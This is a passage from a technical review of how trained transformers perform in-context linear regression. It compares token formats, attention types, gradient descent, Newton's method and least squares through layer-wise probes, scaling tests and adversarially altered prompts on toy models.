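OLS has no error in any row, so each error is also the mean squared distance from OLS. With 40 examples, the mask makes that distance about six times larger, but the causal model is still far closer to OLS than a model with the hand-set weights can get. Models that repeat one layer 24 times are more like the hand-set design, and the mask raises their error more, from 0.0086 to 0.19.

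Limited training data may explain part of the causal model's higher error, since the models saw the same 64,000 sequences 100 times. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the examples during training, the causal model's error fell from 0.016 to 0.011, while the full-attention model's error hardly changed.

The causal mask can't explain why the deep separate-token models match OLS, because it makes models match OLS less closely. It can't explain the single-layer match to gradient descent either, since the query in a one-layer model attends to every example with or without a mask. The mask could matter in deep linear models with narrow tokens. Bordelon and colleagues let all labelled examples attend to each other, so their results on depth may not apply to causal versions of their model.

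Relative to always answering zero, the full-attention model's error at 40 examples is 0.0005, about the same as the 0.0006 of Garg and colleagues' separate-token model. If the full-attention model used joint tokens, a deep softmax model can come very close to OLS in that format. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two studies also differ in depth, dimension and training data.

### One layer of softmax attention

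He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single layer of softmax attention without a feed-forward network on joint tokens, and computed the loss only on the query. The prompts had 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal variance of 1.

In the trained models, each head scores an example by ω(xᵢ·x) and multiplies the resulting weighted average of the labels by a number μ. With one head, ω was about 0.52. With two heads, the model learned opposite values, about 0.13 and −0.13 for ω and 3.5 and −3.5 for μ. Scores this small keep the exponential nearly linear. Subtracting one head from the other cancels the plain average of the labels and leaves approximately

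(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x,

where x̄ is the average input. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent, since it is one GD step with the average input subtracted. The learned step size η was 0.887, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.879. Four heads gave the same predictor as two, while one head had a higher error.

Subtracting the average can matter in very short prompts. In the two-example prompt used earlier to compare softmax and linear attention, the scores are 2 and 1, and the labels are also 2 and 1. With η = 1, an ordinary GD step predicts 2.5 and the debiased version predicts 0.25. With 40 examples, the average input is close to zero, and the two versions have almost the same error.

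He and colleagues describe this predictor as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a proportional factor. In the limit of many dimensions, with ξ dimensions per example, they prove that its error is at most

1 + 1/[σ²(1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ)]

times the lowest possible error. For their noise level and eight examples per dimension, this bound is 2.1. But both errors include the noise in the query's own label, which no method can predict. Without that noise, the remaining errors in the same limit are 0.121 for the GD step and 0.014 for ridge, a ratio of almost nine. If the noise were as large as the signal, the ratio would be only 1.6. "Near-optimal" here is compatible with a large gap between one GD step and ridge.

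At the training length of 40 examples, one softmax layer with two heads does about as well as one linear layer. When He and colleagues tested prompts of up to 100 examples, the softmax models kept improving, while the linear layer got worse beyond 40. The linear layer multiplies the sum over examples by a fixed step size, so it overshoots on longer prompts. By the formula for a fixed step, its error beyond the noise rises from 0.14 at 40 examples to 1.6 at 100, which is worse than always predicting zero. Dividing the sum by the actual number of examples would instead lower the error to 0.07. Softmax does this division automatically, but so do other normalised functions, including a linear one, and He and colleagues found that these learn nearly the same predictor.

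For very long prompts, even a single softmax head can predict the correct label. With standard Gaussian inputs, exponential weighting shifts the average input to ωx, so the weighted average label becomes ω(w·x), and setting μ to 1/ω gives the correct answer. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that training reaches the Bayes-optimal error in this limit. One GD step and OLS also agree in this limit, so matching their predictions wouldn't show which of them the layer computes.

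Softmax seems to make little difference in the later layers of deep models either. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first, which pairs tokens, barely changed the error.

### The training loss and the number of examples

With very few examples, OLS and a single GD step both predict values near zero, so their predictions differ more on some longer prompts. The table shows the average squared difference between their predictions for noiseless standard Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, using the best step size for each prompt length. The values are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

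| Examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between OLS and one GD step | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The algorithms differ most when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. Von Oswald and colleagues tested their single layer at that ratio, so its match to a gradient descent step isn't a result of using prompts on which the algorithms differ little. The algorithms differ much less at eight examples per dimension, the ratio that He and colleagues used.

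OLS and ridge are also easiest to tell apart near this ratio if the labels are noisy. With noise variance 1 in 20 dimensions, the noise gives OLS an expected error of 20 at 22 examples, the same as always predicting zero. The error from noise falls to about 1 at 40 examples and about 0.05 at 400. A study with long prompts could therefore report that a model matches OLS when it actually computes ridge.

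A loss on every prefix includes the prompt lengths that distinguish OLS from a GD step, whereas a loss on the query alone depends on the length the experimenter picks. That choice can matter more than the type of loss. For prompts of 0 to 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the average error is 0.26 for OLS and 0.58 for a GD step with one fixed total step size. For the query after 40 examples, the errors are 0 and 0.34. The advantage of OLS over a single step is therefore about the same under both losses, at 0.32 and 0.34. With a query-only loss after 400 examples, it would fall to 0.05, and training would put little pressure on the model to go beyond one step.

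Theory also suggests that the type of loss matters little for accuracy. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds of the same order for training with a loss on every prefix and for training with a loss on predicting each label from all the other examples. In their experiments on several kinds of function, a model with joint tokens and no causal mask performed about as well as a GPT-2-style causal model. These results concern the size of the errors, so the two models could still use different algorithms.

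A query-only loss at one prompt length also doesn't constrain how the model behaves at other lengths. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that one linear attention layer can come close to tuned ridge regression, up to constant factors, when test prompts are about as long as training prompts. It may do worse when the lengths are very different.

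Deep models trained at one prompt length can also look like OLS at that length and much less like it on shorter prompts. Ding and colleagues' full-attention model, trained with 40 examples per prompt, was very close to OLS at that length. With 16 examples in 16 dimensions, where OLS is still exact, its error was 18% of the error from always answering zero. Garg and colleagues' model, which was trained on every prefix, had an error of only 2% when the number of examples equalled the number of dimensions, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

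## Layer-by-layer comparisons with gradient descent and Newton's method

A deep model could use gradient descent internally and still match OLS in its final predictions. The speed at which its predictions improve from layer to layer can help show whether it does. In deep separate-token models, predictions improve much faster than under gradient descent with a fixed step size, at close to the rate of iterative Newton. Joint-token models with linear attention show a similar speedup, so the faster rate isn't specific to separate tokens.

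### How iterative Newton approaches least squares

Write S for XᵀX. OLS needs the inverse of S, and iterative Newton approaches that inverse by improving an estimate M:

M₀ = αS

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

After k iterations the weights are MₖXᵀy. The method needs only multiplication and subtraction, which transformer layers can do. It is second-order, meaning it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

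In a direction with curvature s, M acts as a single number m, and 1 − sm is the fraction of the weight still missing. One iteration changes that fraction to

1 − s(2m − sm²) = (1 − sm)².

Newton therefore squares the remaining error, while a GD step of fixed size multiplies it by a constant.

The two-dimensional example from earlier has curvatures 4 and 1. With α = 1/16, M₀ has entries 1/4 and 1/16. The first is the exact inverse of 4, so only the weak direction has error, which starts at 15/16. GD with a total step size of 1/4 also fits the strong direction in one step, and it multiplies the error in the weak direction by 0.75 per step.

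| Newton iterations | Error in the weak direction | GD steps needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 15 |
| 7 | 0.00026 | 29 |
| 8 | 0.00000007 | 58 |

Newton's method starts slowly because squaring a number close to 1 barely changes it. After this slow start, each further iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it.

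Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, require the starting scale α to be less than 2 divided by the square of the largest curvature, so the limit here is 1/8. At exactly 1/8, the error in the strong direction starts at −1, becomes 1 after squaring, and stays at 1.

### Predictions from each layer

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* applies this idea to Garg and colleagues' setup, a 12-layer model with separate tokens for inputs and labels. The researchers froze the trained model and, for each layer, trained a new linear readout to predict the label from the query's token. They then compared the 12 successive predictions with successive steps of known algorithms.

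They used two measures of similarity. The first is the cosine between two methods' lists of errors, with one error for each number of examples. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional. The second is the cosine between the methods' induced weights. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations or GD steps that gave the highest similarity. The table shows the results for the error measure. They tested GD only at 1 step and at multiples of 50.

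| Layer | Best number of Newton iterations | Similarity | Best number of GD steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 | about 1,250 | 0.987 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grows roughly fourfold every two layers, so a single layer can make as much progress as hundreds of steps. When the prompt has more examples than dimensions, the error falls at an accelerating rate from layer 3 to layer 8, as it does with Newton's method. Progress then slows, and the researchers suspect this is because so little error remains.

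The pattern also appeared in a model with one attention head per layer, in a 24-layer model, and with slightly noisy labels, for which the researchers applied Newton's method to XᵀX + λI. They also retrained readouts in the same way for a 10-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. Its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer, so retraining a readout doesn't by itself create the appearance of progress.

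### How much the similarity scores can distinguish

The highest similarities are close for Newton and GD. At layer 7, the best match is 0.980 for Newton and 0.974 for GD. For induced weights, GD scores higher in the later layers, with 0.978 at layer 12 compared with 0.974 for Newton. These gaps are too small to identify an algorithm, so the evidence for Newton comes from how the best-matching number of steps grows with depth.

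Conjugate gradient also resembles the model. It uses gradients but chooses each direction to avoid undoing earlier progress. Its best error similarities at layers 3, 7 and 9 are 0.937, 0.982 and 0.994, slightly above Newton's. The researchers set it aside because the number of steps it needs grows faster, from 1 at layer 3 to about 12 at layer 7 and 37 at layer 9. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature as it runs, keeps pace with the model from layer 6 to layer 11. The researchers therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, not necessarily iterative Newton.

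A poor predictor can also score high on error similarity. Layers 1 and 2 have an error similarity of about 0.95 with one GD step, yet their induced weights have almost no similarity to those of Newton's method or GD. As in the depth sweep by Akyürek and colleagues, a model that has learned almost nothing can resemble GD after very few steps, because both predict values close to zero.

### Could better step sizes rescue gradient descent?

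The GD in this comparison uses one fixed step size, but a transformer can learn a different one for each layer. A short calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the inputs and weights are standard Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and there are r examples per dimension. In the limit of many dimensions, K steps with the best separate step sizes for that prompt length leave an error of

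1/(1 + r + r² + … + rᴷ),

where always answering zero has an error of 1.

For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, r is 2, and 12 GD steps with well-chosen step sizes leave an error of about 0.0001. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model had an error of 0.0006. Plain GD can therefore reach the model's accuracy at the end of the prompt in 12 steps, though it would need far more with a fixed step size.

The result is different at 20 examples, where some directions have almost no curvature. With r = 1 the formula becomes 1/(K + 1), so twelve GD steps leave an error of 0.08. The transformer's error was 0.02, which GD would need 49 steps to reach. Each layer must therefore be doing more than a plain GD step, and the clearest evidence comes from prompts with about as many examples as dimensions.

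The researchers made the problem harder for GD by training and testing on unevenly spread inputs. In each prompt, the inputs had variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions changed at random between prompts. The model still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before, while GD needed about 2,000 steps. Because the directions changed, the model must have computed its correction for the curvature from the examples in each prompt.

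### Are the slow first layers pairing the tokens?

The model makes no useful predictions until layer 3, possibly because the first two layers combine each input with its label. The proofs and small-model experiments make this explanation plausible.

However, pairing alone may not account for both layers. Xing and colleagues' two-layer models paired separate tokens and still predicted better than one GD step, so one layer can be enough for pairing. Xing and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model with the same token format on a different task, in which a small tanh neural network produced the labels. That model appeared to use its first five layers for preparation, so the length of the slow phase depends on the task as well as the format.

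The readout also uses only the query's token. Early layers could therefore do a lot of computation on the examples without the readout detecting it until a later layer moves the results to the query.

The researchers didn't test whether pairing explains the slow start. They didn't look for copied inputs in the label tokens, block attention between neighbouring tokens, or take the same readings from a joint-token model. The joint-token comparison would be the most informative about format. If pairing causes part of the delay, a deep softmax model trained on joint tokens with the same mask and loss should start to improve about one layer earlier.

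### Building Newton's method into a transformer

A transformer can in principle run iterative Newton on separate tokens. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* proves that k iterations take k + 8 layers, using tokens whose width grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Three layers prepare the starting estimate, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers produce the prediction.

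In this design, each input token stores xⱼ and Mₖxⱼ, and attention among the input tokens updates Mₖxⱼ. The model doesn't use the labels until the Newton iterations are finished. A later layer then copies each Mₖxⱼ into the token of its label and multiplies it by the label, and the products sum to the weights MₖXᵀy. A separate-token model therefore doesn't have to pair inputs with labels before it starts the iterations.

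The trained model can't be following this design exactly. The design needs k + 8 layers for k iterations, so 12 layers allow only four, whereas the trained 12-layer model performs as well as about 21. The Newton layers in the proof also use full attention with a ReLU, while the trained model uses softmax and a causal mask. The researchers sketch an extension to causal attention for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, but don't prove it in full.

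Giannou and colleagues give a shorter construction with linear attention, in which k iterations of Newton's method take k + 3 layers. Each input shares a token with its label, and the token has extra entries for intermediate results. Transformers can therefore implement Newton's method with either format, so a model's format couldn't be inferred from a match to Newton's method.

They also trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on 50 examples in 10 dimensions. The outputs fell between those of the ordinary Newton's method and a third-order version that cubes the remaining error at each iteration. In the two-dimensional example, the third-order version would leave an error of 0.005 after four iterations, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary method.

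Giannou and colleagues explain the result by counting powers of the matrix that the model must invert. One linear attention layer can triple the highest power, so two layers can reach the ninth. Two iterations of the ordinary Newton's method reach the seventh power, and two of the third-order version reach the seventeenth. Their evidence from trained models is less exact: they plot the output as one coordinate of a fixed query varies. Adding layers beyond the fourth improved results little, which they attribute to difficulties in training.

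### How GD++ can reach the same rate

GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues found in joint-token models, can also reach a second-order convergence rate. In the proof in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, all layers but the last change the inputs to make the loss's curvature more equal across directions, and the last layer takes a single GD step.

At each layer, the proof sets the strength of the change, γ, to one third divided by the largest remaining curvature. If κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, the new ratio is

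(4κ/9)/(1 − 1/(3κ))².

In the two-dimensional example, the ratio of the two curvatures starts at 4 and falls to 2.12, 1.32, 1.05 and 1.002. Near the end, each layer roughly squares the ratio's distance from 1, much as Newton's method squares its error. One GD step with the best step size then leaves an error of 0.0009 in each direction. GD++ reaches this error in five layers, whereas six Newton iterations leave an error of 0.016. The same settings work for every prompt whose curvatures lie between 1 and 4.

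The theorem shows that good settings exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them. The paper's trained GD++ models show the expected acceleration on noiseless prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. Adding a second layer cut the error by a factor of 5, and adding a third, fourth and fifth cut it by further factors of about 18, 190 and 870. At this ratio of examples to dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues' formula implies that each extra layer of plain GD with one shared step size would cut the error by less than half.

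The ill-conditioned data don't rule out GD++ either. They rule out a curvature correction that is the same for every prompt, but GD++ computes its correction from the inputs in the prompt. In a footnote, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* acknowledges that a variant of GD can mimic Newton and treats this as support for its claim. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* offers its theorem as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behaviour.

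Studies that report gradient descent and those that report Newton's method may be describing related computations under different names. In both Newton's method and GD++, the highest available power of XᵀX grows exponentially with the number of steps, unlike in plain GD. However, Newton's method stores an estimate of the inverse, while GD++ rewrites the inputs and labels.

Joint-token models with several linear layers already depart from plain GD toward second-order methods, which weakens the idea that joint tokens lead each layer to act like a GD step while separate tokens lead to something else. Layer-by-layer measurements of a deep softmax model on joint tokens would show whether the architecture that matches OLS does the same.

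### Probes for Xᵀy and the OLS weights

Akyürek and colleagues tested whether a 16-layer separate-token model encodes two quantities that a regression algorithm might compute, the sum Xᵀy and the OLS weights. They trained the model on four-dimensional problems, froze it, and then trained probes to recover each quantity from the token vectors at each layer. Each probe takes a learned weighted average of the vectors across positions, then applies either a linear map or a small neural network.

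Probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the OLS weights from about layer 12, but could recover neither from the input layer. They relied mostly on label tokens, where a causal model can combine each label with the input before it. Small neural networks recovered both quantities better than linear maps did, so the model doesn't store them in the simple form that hand-built constructions use.

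As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on prompts that all shared the same weight vector, so it could do the task without learning from the examples. Probes did significantly worse on that model. This makes it less likely that the probes' success on the main model came entirely from the probes' own computation, although Akyürek and colleagues still describe the evidence as preliminary.

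Computing Xᵀy before the weights fits both GD and ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues chose these two quantities because they expected both kinds of algorithm to compute them, so finding them can't show which one the model uses. The result fits less well with the Newton construction described above, which multiplies each input by the inverse estimate before combining inputs with labels and never computes Xᵀy on its own. However, trained models could run Newton's method in another order.

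The probe for the OLS weights is also weak evidence about which method the model uses. With four or more noiseless examples in four dimensions, the OLS weights equal the hidden weights w, so any method that solves the task could lead the model to store them. Failing to find them would not count against GD either, because the layers in von Oswald and colleagues' construction update labels and predictions without storing a weight vector.

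### What readouts and probes leave open

Like the probes for copied inputs, these readouts and probes can detect information that later layers never use. Each retrained readout is also trained to predict the correct label, so its prediction at layer 5 may be better than any the model itself would produce from that layer.

The method also compares only the algorithms that researchers think to include, and it uses the most favourable number of steps for each. Two algorithms whose intermediate predictions are similar will both score well, as Newton's method and conjugate gradient do here.

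Changing the model's internal state would provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers could take two prompts with the same inputs but different labels, run the model halfway, and swap the vectors at the label tokens. The Newton construction doesn't use the labels until the iterations are finished, so the model should give the other prompt's answer almost exactly. If each layer uses the labels to update a running solution, the answer should still depend partly on the original labels. The swap would show when the model uses the labels, but not whether it runs GD or Newton, since either method can be implemented so that it uses the labels only at the end. None of these studies ran such a test.

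## Tests outside the training distribution

When prompts differ enough from those in training, deep models with separate tokens match neither gradient descent nor ordinary least squares. A single linear attention layer with joint tokens still matches a gradient descent step. Token format could reconcile the two findings as descriptions of one algorithm if deep models paired their tokens and then ran gradient descent. In that case, the models should keep running it on unfamiliar prompts. If they follow neither rule there, "gradient descent" and "least squares" describe only their behavior on familiar prompts.

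### What a change of scale can tell apart

If w becomes ten times larger, so does every label in the prompt. The same is true of the weights from OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, iterative Newton, and any number of GD or GD++ steps starting at zero, because all of these rules are linear in the labels. Their errors therefore stay the same relative to the size of the labels, so a model whose relative error grows can't be implementing any of them exactly.

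OLS still finds the right weights when the inputs are larger, but GD and Newton's method can diverge. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the inputs raises the curvatures from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4. A GD step of total size 1/4 then gives the weights (4, 1) instead of (1, 1), and a second step gives (−8, 1). Newton's method with its starting scale fixed at 1/16 also diverges, with the error in the strong direction going from −15 to 225 in one iteration. A network could in principle compute these constants from the prompt, but constants fixed in training stop working when the inputs grow. Failure on larger inputs is therefore evidence against OLS but compatible with GD or Newton's method.

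Hagiwara names queries outside the training range as the next test for the two-layer models that may have learned to divide. Spreading out the example inputs would better distinguish division from gradient descent with a fixed step size, because only division adjusts to the new variance. Moving only the query is less useful because both methods give predictions that are linear in the query.

### One linear layer keeps matching gradient descent

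Von Oswald and colleagues tested their single joint-token layer on inputs from a wider range and on larger weight vectors than those in training. In both tests, its loss matched that of the GD step. GD's loss rose quickly outside the training range because they had tuned its learning rate for input entries between −1 and 1. By a short calculation for 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the tuned step does no better than always predicting zero once the inputs are 1.4 times as large as in training. With inputs twice as large, its error is five times that of always predicting zero.

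This agreement outside the training range follows almost automatically from the agreement inside it. The layer's output and the prediction of a GD step are both polynomials in the entries of the tokens, and two polynomials that agree throughout a range have the same coefficients, so they agree everywhere. This argument does not apply to a model with softmax, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, which can fit a rule closely on one range and depart from it on another.

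The deeper linear models are a harder test because their polynomials have a much higher degree, so small mismatches can grow faster. The looped two-layer model and the five-layer model both tracked GD++ well on shifted data. A joint-token model with several layers can therefore stay close to one algorithm outside its training range, at least if it consists only of linear attention.

### Deep models trained on half of the directions

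Hill and colleagues kept Garg and colleagues' setup, with separate tokens and 40 examples in 20 dimensions, but in their main experiment they drew all training inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the model on new prompts from that subspace, from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace, and from the full space. Given enough examples, OLS solves all three. The transformer predicted well in the training subspace and badly in the other two tests.

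This rules out OLS in all 20 dimensions. It is weaker evidence against an algorithm with learned settings, because the training prompts contain no information about the missing directions. A single linear attention layer trained on these prompts would learn a preconditioned GD step, x·(C Σ yᵢxᵢ), but no prompt would affect the part of C that handles the missing directions. If training started from small weights, that part would stay small, so the layer would output values close to zero there and fail the test even though it computes a GD step.

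Hill and colleagues rule out one version of this explanation, that the transformer simply does OLS on the familiar part of each input. They ran OLS on the same prompts with the unfamiliar part removed, and its errors differed from the transformer's on prompts that mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions. GD or ridge restricted to the familiar part might still fit better.

In a second experiment, the inputs filled the whole space but the training weights w lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer again failed on weights outside that subspace. Here, however, the best predictor for the training prompts would fail too. It searches only the subspace, so it needs 10 examples instead of 20 but can't represent any w outside it.

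Two of Hill and colleagues' measurements suggest that the transformer had learned something like this. When they trained models on weight subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, each model's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of its subspace. The induced weights had an average length of 0.35 inside the 10-dimensional training subspace and 0.04 outside it.

Hill and colleagues treat the gap of several orders of magnitude between the transformer and OLS on familiar prompts as a basic failure to match OLS, but their ridge baseline had a similarly large gap. OLS is exact on noiseless data apart from rounding, so even a slight ridge penalty makes the error many times larger. A short calculation for 40 examples in 20 dimensions shows that ridge with a penalty of about 0.3 would have a scaled error of 0.0006, the same as Garg and colleagues' transformer. The gap rules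 out exact OLS but provides little evidence about which approximate method the model resembles.

Hill and colleagues tested a model on clean labels after it had been trained on noisy ones. It performed much like ridge and worse than OLS. They cite this as evidence that the learned method depends on the training data. It does, but ridge with a penalty suited to the training noise would behave the same way.

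They also multiplied all inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of OLS and ridge hardly changed, while the transformer's error grew rapidly as inputs moved away from the training scale. Training on three input scales instead of one substantially reduced the problem. Gradient descent (GD) with a fixed step size would also fail on larger inputs, so this test distinguishes the transformer from OLS but not from GD.

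Unfamiliar prompts also look different inside the network. Hill and colleagues took the final vectors at the input positions of each prompt and computed the directions in which they varied most. For familiar prompts, the top two directions were almost identical from one prompt to the next, a pattern they call a spectral signature. In a test based on it, 94% of familiar prompts fell within the expected region, compared with 19% of prompts from the unseen directions. A stronger signature also correlated with lower error. The signature can help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the transformer uses.

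### Larger coefficients

Larger labels give a cleaner test because every candidate algorithm should pass it. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with separate tokens for inputs and labels. A polynomial of degree 1 is a line, a + bx, which two examples determine. In training, a, b and x lay between −1 and 1. At test time, x stayed in that range, but the range for a and b was up to ten times as wide.

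The table gives squared errors for lines. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Training scale | Twice | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Transformer trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Transformer with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Transformer with feed-forward encoder and decoder | 0.00001 | 0.045 | 4.4 | 31 |
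| Model without attention, given (x, y) pairs | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 42 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Rule linear in the labels, with the transformer's initial error | 0.000009 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |

If a rule's predictions are linear in the labels, making the labels ten times larger multiplies its squared error by 100. The same change multiplied the transformer's error by about three million, from near zero to more than 60% of the error from always predicting zero. This rules out OLS, ridge with a fixed penalty, GD, GD++ and Newton's method as exact descriptions of the model on all prompts.

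Naim and colleagues offer two architectural explanations. The first is the final layer normalisation, just before the model reads out its prediction. It limits the size of the last vector, and therefore of the prediction. They prove that a model with this component can't compute any non-constant polynomial over all inputs. Standard GPT-2-style models have it, so none of them can compute OLS on every prompt. The proof doesn't depend on how the prompt presents the data, so it holds for joint tokens too.

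The limit isn't the main cause of the failure, though. A model trained without the final normalisation predicted just as well on prompts from the training distribution but had an error of 36 at ten times the scale. When Naim and colleagues multiplied only the labels in a prompt, both models' predictions grew more slowly than the labels.

Their second explanation is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. They measure this as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights, which is 80 if a query attends equally to 80 tokens and 1 if it attends to only one. When the examples were familiar but the queries came from nine times the training range, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8. A model that attends to so few tokens can't make much use of the other examples.

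This measurement used distant queries rather than larger coefficients, so it doesn't show that attention concentrates when the coefficients grow. Concentration may make some failures worse, but the model with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, failed by about the same amount. Naim and colleagues also tried flattening the softmax after training and throughout training, and neither helped.

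Two kinds of model avoid the sudden collapse, and both make predictions that are linear in the labels. One is von Oswald and colleagues' trained single layer. The other is Naim and colleagues' hybrid, in which a transformer processes only the inputs and a ridge formula then fits the labels. The hybrid's error rose about a hundredfold, as expected for a linear rule. The failing models all contain components that can respond nonlinearly to labels, such as feed-forward networks or normalisation. Training made their responses nearly correct within the training range but did not constrain them outside it.

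Naim and colleagues also replaced the linear maps into and out of the token vectors with small feed-forward networks, but kept inputs and labels in separate tokens. The failure remained. The closest they come to joint tokens is the model without attention, which processes each (x, y) pair together and then averages the results. It failed too, so pairing inputs with labels in advance doesn't by itself prevent the collapse. But because this model isn't a transformer, its failure doesn't show what a deep transformer would do with joint tokens.

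### Prompts altered to mislead

Anwar and colleagues altered examples in a prompt to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. If two models follow the same algorithm, an altered prompt that works on one should also work on the other.

For one GD step, simple algebra gives the alteration that produces a chosen wrong answer. In the two-dimensional example, changing the second label from 1 to 36 raises the prediction from a step of total size 1/4 from 1.25 to the chosen answer, (2 × 2 + 36 × 1)/4 = 10. OLS predicts 37 from the same altered prompt, which is also wrong.

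Anwar and colleagues derived prompt alterations that would make a single layer of linear attention give a chosen answer, and tried them on GPT-2-style models of several depths. All the models worked with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. The altered prompts drove trained linear layers to the chosen answer. They also caused large errors in the GPT-2-style models, but those models didn't give the chosen answer, so they weren't taking a single step of gradient descent, as their accuracy on ordinary prompts had already shown. The comparison didn't include longer runs of gradient descent or GD++.

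The linear model used joint tokens and the GPT-2-style models used separate ones. The two kinds of model also differed in depth, attention, feed-forward networks, mask and loss, so the poor transfer can't be attributed to format.

The comparison with OLS gave more mixed results. Anwar and colleagues altered the inputs of three examples and measured how much the transformers' predictions differed from those of OLS. The difference grew as the chosen answer moved away from the true one. Prompts designed to mislead OLS had similar effects on transformers of some depths but not others. Prompts designed to mislead the transformers produced much larger differences between their predictions and those of OLS. The transformers seem to share some of the weaknesses of OLS and to have others that OLS lacks.

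Anwar and colleagues also compared GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random seed. Altered prompts transferred well between models when they had three or six layers, but less well as the models got larger. The larger models shared a token format and performed similarly on ordinary prompts, so format can't explain why they differed on altered ones. A difference between one joint-token model and one separate-token model could therefore also come from the seed alone. Anwar and colleagues caution that the large models might be running different algorithms or the same algorithm with different settings.

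Further training on altered prompts made the GPT-2-style models much more robust to such alterations. When the inputs were altered, the models lost little accuracy on ordinary prompts. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate on familiar data but behave very differently on altered data.

### Approximating an algorithm only on the training range

One reply to these results is that a model may approximate an algorithm only on its training range. For example, x − x³/6 is within about 1% of sin x up to x = 1, but at x = 4 it gives −6.7, while sin x is −0.76. The formula is still a good approximation near zero. Similarly, a deep model could stay close to OLS on familiar prompts, and even improve from layer to layer much as Newton's method does, without computing OLS on other prompts.

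The training-range experiments partly support this reply. When Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, its error was 0.03 at five times the original coefficient scale and 1.6 at ten times. Widening the training range therefore raised the scale at which the model failed.

A prompt can fall outside the training distribution even when every number in it is within the training range. A model trained on values between −10 and 10 had an error of 0.13 at the original scale, about 30% of the error from always answering zero. Every number in those test prompts was within its training range, but the inputs were all between −1 and 1, which almost never happens in a long prompt when inputs can be as large as 10.

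Models that do equally well on the training distribution can differ in how general their learned methods are. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), one layer of linear attention repeats its update several times to recover the weights of a regression problem. Training with more repetitions pushed the model towards a general gradient descent solver and improved its results outside the training distribution, although its loss on the training distribution was zero throughout.

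Given this reply, the match to OLS still holds as a description of predictions on familiar prompts, but the reply doesn't support the stronger claim that a deep separate-token model pairs its tokens and then runs exactly the algorithm found in linear joint-token models. Such a model would still scale its predictions with the labels, and the transformers that Naim and colleagues tested don't.

None of these tests included a deep softmax transformer that was clearly trained on joint tokens. A simple test would be to scale the labels given to such a model and to a separate-token model with the same architecture, mask and loss. If the models had a final normalisation, both would fail at a large enough scale, because it limits the size of their predictions. Training each model with several seeds would show whether the format changes the scale at which failure begins by more than the seed does.
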